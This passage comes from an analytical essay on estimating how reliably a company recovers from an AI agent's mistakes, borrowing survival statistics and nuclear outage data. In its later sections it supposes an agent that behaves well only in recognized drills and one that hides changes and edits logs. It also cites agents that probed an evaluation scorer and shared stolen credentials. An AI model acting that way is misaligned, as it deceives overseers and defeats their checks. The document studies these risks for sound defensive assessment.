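A list of noticed deviations is a biased sample, because the easiest ones to notice are the most likely to be on it. The company can estimate what is missing by auditing runs that raised no alarm.

Suppose an AI system has logged 40 deviations in 10,000 runs and recovered from 36 of them in time, an apparent success rate of 90 percent. Auditors then examine a random sample of 500 of the other 9,960 runs and find three unnoticed deviations, which suggests about 60 across all 9,960. If the system recovered from none of those in time, its success rate is 36 out of about 100 deviations, or roughly 36 percent.

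Three findings are too few for a precise estimate. At 95 percent confidence, the number of unnoticed deviations could be anywhere from about 12 to about 175, which puts the success rate anywhere from 69 percent down to 17 percent. That whole range is well below the 90 percent figure from the log, so a small audit can rule that figure out even though it can't determine the true rate. The audit also has to be better than the monitoring it checks, because auditors who rely on the same alerts will miss the same deviations.

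The company's list will also make detection seem to have become faster, even if nothing has changed. On September 30, the list can include a deviation from January that took six months to notice, but one from September 23 only if somebody noticed it within a week.

### Failures that are still open

Some recovery times are incomplete because the log stopped or the study ended first. These times are censored: the analyst knows only that recovery would have taken longer than the time observed. The Kaplan-Meier method, a standard tool in medical statistics, uses each case for as long as someone could observe it. If $n_i$ deviations are open and under observation just before time $t_i$, and $d_i$ of them recover at that time, the estimated nonrecovery curve is

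$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

Suppose the company follows ten deviations from the moment of the mistake. Two logs stop after three hours, and the study ends after twelve.

| Hours since the mistake | Open and observed | Recovered | Observation ended | Nonrecovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0.60 |
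| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |

The estimated probability of non-recovery at four hours is 0.30. Excluding the three unfinished cases would give one in seven, or 0.14, which is far too optimistic. Counting the two lost cases as unrecovered would give 0.40.

Kaplan-Meier assumes that the lost cases had the same prospects as those that stayed under observation. That is reasonable if the logs stopped for routine maintenance, but not if the agent's mistake also broke the logging, since such cases are probably harder to fix. The analyst can instead report bounds on nonrecovery at hour four, which are 0.20 if both lost cases recovered during the fourth hour and 0.40 if neither did.

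Suppose instead that the logs never stopped, and the two cases ended at hour three because they had caused irreversible harm. Treating them as censored would give the same curve, with an estimated 70 percent of deviations recovered by hour four and 85 percent by hour twelve. But only six of the ten had recovered by hour four and seven by hour twelve. Of the other three, two had ended in harm and one was still open.

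The calculation went wrong because it let the harmed cases recover later, along with the rest. Harm is a competing outcome, meaning that it removes any chance of a timely recovery. The probability that recovery comes first is

$$\hat F_{\text{rec}}(t) = \sum_{t_i \le t} \hat S(t_{i-1})\,\frac{d_i}{n_i},$$

where $\hat S$ is now the probability that neither recovery nor harm has happened yet. For the ten deviations, the sum is $0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7$. The formula also works when some cases end in harm and others are censored.

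The 85 percent figure is still useful as an estimate of how often recovery would come within twelve hours if harm never came first, so it could supply the recovery side of a model in which recovery competes with harm, like the one with $r$ and $h$. This works only if harm and recovery are independent, which is unlikely in most cases because a subtle mistake may be both slower to find and more damaging.

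### Averages and long tails

A company may know only its average recovery time, which is weak evidence of how often it recovers before a deadline. Suppose nine recoveries take six minutes each and the tenth takes ten hours. The average is about 65 minutes, yet nine of the ten recoveries would meet a one-hour deadline. A team that took 65 minutes every time would have about the same average but always miss that deadline.

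Long recoveries also make the average unstable. For outages that began with a fault in the plant's own equipment, the estimated mean recovery time rose from 4.5 hours in the 2018 edition of the report series to 18.6 hours in Johnson and Ma's, while the median rose only from 0.9 to 1.7 hours. The two editions used data from different periods, and the later estimate rests on 16 events, one of which lasted six days.

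A constant recovery rate calculated from an average recovery time can overstate the share of failures still unresolved early on and understate it later. For weather-related outages, a constant rate based on the 44-hour mean leaves 91 percent unresolved after four hours, compared with 59 percent on the fitted curve. After two weeks, it leaves about one in 1,900 unresolved, compared with one in 44 on the fitted curve. An analyst needs the individual recovery times, or at least the share of recoveries completed before the relevant deadline.

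### Drills with inserted faults

In a drill, someone inserts a fault on purpose and times the whole response. For example, the company might put a wrong price into a realistic copy of its database without telling the agent or the engineers. The company then knows when the fault began, and it counts the fault as a failure if nobody notices it.

Suppose the company runs 20 drills and recovers within the window every time. If the true probability of failure were $p$, the chance of 20 straight successes would be $(1-p)^{20}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $p \approx 0.14$. The drills therefore show, at 95 percent confidence, only that recovery fails in at most 14 percent of cases.

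| Drills, all successful | 95 percent upper bound on failure | Jeffreys estimate of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 2.4% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.8% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.17% |

With one failure, the company would need many more drills, 93 in total with 92 successful, to bound the failure probability at 5 percent.

The Jeffreys estimate in the last column adds half a failure and half a success to the counts, so $k$ failures in $n$ drills give $(k+0.5)/(n+1)$. This keeps the estimate above zero when no failure has occurred. Johnson and Ma use it to estimate how often a reactor trip (an automatic or manual shutdown) causes a loss of offsite power. One such loss in 787 trips gives an estimate of 0.0019.

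An analyst who adds up expected harm over many accident sequences would normally want the Jeffreys estimate, because using an upper bound for every input would inflate the total. Someone who has to show that the probability of failure stays below a limit needs the bound. Reporting only the 2.4 percent estimate after 20 drills would mislead readers, since the same calculation puts the 95th percentile at about 9 percent.

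All these figures assume that the drills are independent. If the company used four faults five times each, and a given fault always had the same outcome, it would have only four independent results, and the upper bound would be 53 percent.

They also assume that drills resemble real failures. Suppose the company can imitate only 80 percent of the failures it expects, and gives no credit for the others. After 20 successes, the bound on overall failure is

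$$0.8 \times 0.14 + 0.2 \approx 0.31.$$

Running 299 successful drills would lower it only to 0.21. At that point the company would learn more from inventing a new kind of fault than from repeating the old ones. It would also have to schedule drills at night and on weekends.

### Several routes at once

The company might have three ways to catch a wrong price: the agent's own review, an engineer who receives a database alert, and a nightly comparison with the supplier's list. If each fails in 10 percent of cases and the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.1 percent of cases, as with the three cooling routes. If a shared cause makes all three fail 5 percent of the time, the combined failure rate rises to about 5.1 percent. A wrong currency label on the supplier's list could be such a cause if all three checks rely on that list.

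The correct product uses conditional probabilities. For routes A, B and C,

$$P(\text{all fail}) = P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ fails} \mid A \text{ fails}) \times P(C \text{ fails} \mid A \text{ and } B \text{ fail}).$$

The later factors can be much larger than each route's ordinary failure rate. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, people let through 95 percent of those that the automated check had missed. They also let through most of the other dangerous commands, so the overlap between the two routes' failures mattered less than how poorly people caught such commands overall.

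In nuclear records, the overlap can depend strongly on the cause. Johnson and Ma studied 22 events in which at least one reactor at a multi-reactor site lost offsite power. In six of them, every reactor at the site lost it. Those six included both events that began on the wider grid, but none of the seven that began with a reactor's own equipment. A grid failure can also affect many sites, and the NRC notes that the August 2003 blackout cut offsite power at nine plants. Applying the overall ratio of six in 22 to a grid failure would badly understate the overlap, though two events are too few for a firm estimate.

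Ordinary drills are an inefficient way to measure the later factors. If the agent misses 10 percent of faults, only about two in 20 drills will show how engineers perform after the agent has failed. The company could instead test the engineers only on faults that the agent missed, and then test the nightly comparison on faults that both missed.

Without such tests, the company can only bound the joint failure rate directly. Bounding it at 5 percent would take 59 drills without a joint failure, and supporting the figure of 0.1 percent would take almost 3,000. If a shared cause defeats all the routes 5 percent of the time, a series of 20 drills would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing it.

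### When expert judgement can stand in

Experts can reasonably estimate steps that they have seen many times and that someone can check later. A database administrator may know how long it takes to load two terabytes from a backup, but is a poor source on how many of the agent's mistakes go unnoticed, because nobody has seen those mistakes. Dissatisfaction with expert estimates dates back at least to the 1980s, when Sandia National Laboratories developed a recovery method for the NRC and considered it an improvement that analysts would depend less on subjective judgement about diagnosis.

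An expert's estimate should come as a range, because a single value can overstate the credit even when it is right on average. Suppose an expert thinks the recovery rate is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75 per hour. At the average rate of 0.5, 13.5 percent of failures remain unrecovered after four hours. But the slower rate leaves 37 percent and the faster rate leaves 5 percent, for an average of 21 percent, because the slower rate raises the unrecovered share by more than the faster rate lowers it.

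It also helps to state how much evidence the judgement is worth. Suppose an expert expects 90 percent of recoveries to succeed, and the analyst treats this as equivalent to 10 drills with 9 successes. The company then runs 20 real drills, and 14 succeed. The combined estimate is $(9+14)/(10+20)$, or 77 percent. If the analyst had treated the judgement as equivalent to 100 drills, the estimate would be 87 percent, even though only 70 percent of the real drills succeeded. The analyst should therefore fix the weight before the drills begin, when nobody knows which choice will give the more convenient answer.

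Expert judgement can be enough if the decision would be the same anywhere in the expert's range. If the expert estimates that a restore takes one to three hours and the window is six days, timing it more precisely will hardly matter. If the window is two hours, the company has to test the restore.

### When old data expire

Nuclear recovery times have changed too. Johnson and Ma's fitted trend shows the typical recovery time for all outages rising from about 1 hour in 1997 to 6.4 hours in 2023. They left out older events because including them would make recovery look too fast. They would have preferred to use only the latest 15 years, as in most of the report, but a lognormal curve, the type they use for recovery times, did not fit those data, so they went back to 1997. Their choice of curve therefore partly determined how much old data they kept. Kaplan-Meier doesn't require a particular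 curve, so it is attractive when an analyst can trust only recent data.

An AI developer may replace a model within months. The old model's recovery record can still be useful, because not every part of a recovery depends on the model.

| What changed | Records to collect again | Records that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Self-correction, the agent's speed, the kinds of mistakes and how people notice them | Time to load a backup that the agent can't alter |
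| The agent's instructions, tools or permissions | Self-correction and time to harm | Time for an engineer to answer an alert, if the alerts are the same |
| Monitoring or staffing | Time to notice, diagnose and authorize a stop | Time to load a backup |
| Backup software or the size of the database | Restore time and success | Self-correction, if the agent doesn't use the backups |
| The number of agents | Any time that depends on shared staff or equipment | Self-correction, if the agents don't interact |

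A better model can have a lower recovery rate. Suppose the old model makes 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones, and corrects 90 percent of the easy errors and 30 percent of the hard ones. It corrects 78 percent overall and leaves 22 errors. The new model makes only 20 easy errors but still makes 20 hard ones, and it corrects each kind at the same rate as the old model. It corrects only 60 percent overall but leaves 16 errors. An analyst who combined the new model's error count with the old model's overall correction rate would expect about 9 errors to remain.

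Something like this may have happened with power outages. The NRC found that outages became less frequent over the decades to 2004, largely because fewer began in the plants and in the switchyards that connect them to the grid, but the average outage became longer. If plants had mainly prevented outages that were quick to fix, the average would have risen even if crews worked just as fast. The NRC's summary doesn't test this explanation.

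The company can repeat a sample of its old drills after an update. Suppose the old version succeeded in 90 of 100 drills and the new one succeeds in 12 of 20. If the true rate were still 90 percent, a result that bad would occur about once in 2,400 attempts, so the analyst should discard the old figure. Pooling all the drills would give 85 percent and hide the change. A short test can rule out the old figure more easily than it can confirm it, because even 17 successes in 20 would be compatible with a true rate as low as 66 percent.

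### The objection that there is no stable rate

One could object that an AI agent has no recovery rate to estimate, because developers replace the model and users give it new tasks. An agent that recognizes a drill may also behave differently than it would in a real incident, which isn't a concern with a broken power line.

Nuclear recovery times also drift, and analysts still use them, so change alone doesn't rule out using a recovery rate for an AI system. A bound that holds until the next update is enough for many decisions. Separate curves for each cause can also help, because a pooled rate changes whenever the mix of failures does. Johnson and Ma sort outages into four categories, according to whether they began with the plant's own equipment, in the switchyard, on the wider grid or with severe weather. They found a rising trend in recovery times for all outages together, but none for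 three of the four categories. This supports separate curves less than it seems to, because the slope for outages that began with a plant's own equipment was almost the same as the overall slope, and 16 events were too few to distinguish it from chance.

The objection is much stronger for an agent that acts strategically. Suppose an agent recognizes 80 percent of drills and always corrects the fault in those, but fails to correct half of the faults it takes to be real. It would succeed in 90 percent of drills and pass 20 in a row about 12 percent of the time. Its failure rate on real faults would be 50 percent, far above the 14 percent bound. More drills of the same kind would measure its behavior in drills more precisely but reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere. This is a practical concern because the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to find out how their evaluation's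 scorer worked.

For deliberate deviations, a worst-case test is more informative than an average. The company could ask a team of people or another AI model to try to defeat its recovery measures in as many ways as possible. Suppose recovery succeeds in 95 percent of trials when the attacker only changes prices, in 90 percent when it hides the changes among routine updates, and in 40 percent when it also edits the logs. The average is 75 percent, but an agent that can choose its method may choose the last one, so the analyst should use 40 percent at most. Recovery might succeed even less often against a more capable agent, because the 40 percent figure covers only the methods tested.

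Some recovery steps don't depend on what the agent intends. If the agent can't access the backups, its intentions won't change how long they take to load. The analyst could credit that loading time without crediting self-correction, but would still have to show that someone would detect a deviation the agent was trying to hide.

Where no test is convincing, the analyst can give no credit for recovery and check how much that changes the result. Suppose recovery succeeds in 80 percent of accidental deviations, and between 0 and 10 percent of all deviations are deliberate. If the analyst gives no credit for recovery from deliberate deviations, the overall probability of nonrecovery is between 0.20 and 0.28. If deliberate deviations do much more harm than accidental ones, the analyst should calculate their contribution to risk separately.

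### What the incident rules would record

Government reporting rules could eventually provide data from many companies. The current rules for AI would provide little about recovery times.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not have to give separate times for detection, containment and restoration. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, requires a similarly short report within 72 hours. Such deadlines apply only to telling the government, so a company could meet them while the agent is still running.

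The European Union asks for more in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Reports of serious incidents involving the most capable models should include the start and end dates, the chain of events, the model involved, the developer's response and an analysis of the root cause. An analyst could get a rough duration from these reports, but dates are too coarse for many harms. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the agents shared stolen credentials 26 minutes after the first leak.

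Even with better timestamps, the reports would be seriously biased toward failures, because these rules mostly cover incidents that caused serious harm or nearly did. Suppose companies recover from 95 of 100 deviations in time and report only the other five. The reports would show five failures and no recoveries, so nobody could calculate the 95 percent success rate from them.

The nuclear rules have a similar gap. Under one provision in the eCFR, plants need not report an individual component's failure if redundant equipment in the same system was available to do the job. But plants also reported outages that ended safely, so Johnson and Ma could build their curves from the event reports. The same regulations require a report when a single cause disables two independent trains, or parallel sets of equipment, in one safety system. An AI rule modelled on that requirement would capture cases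 in which one fault defeated both the agent's own check and the human one, even if a backup then saved the data.
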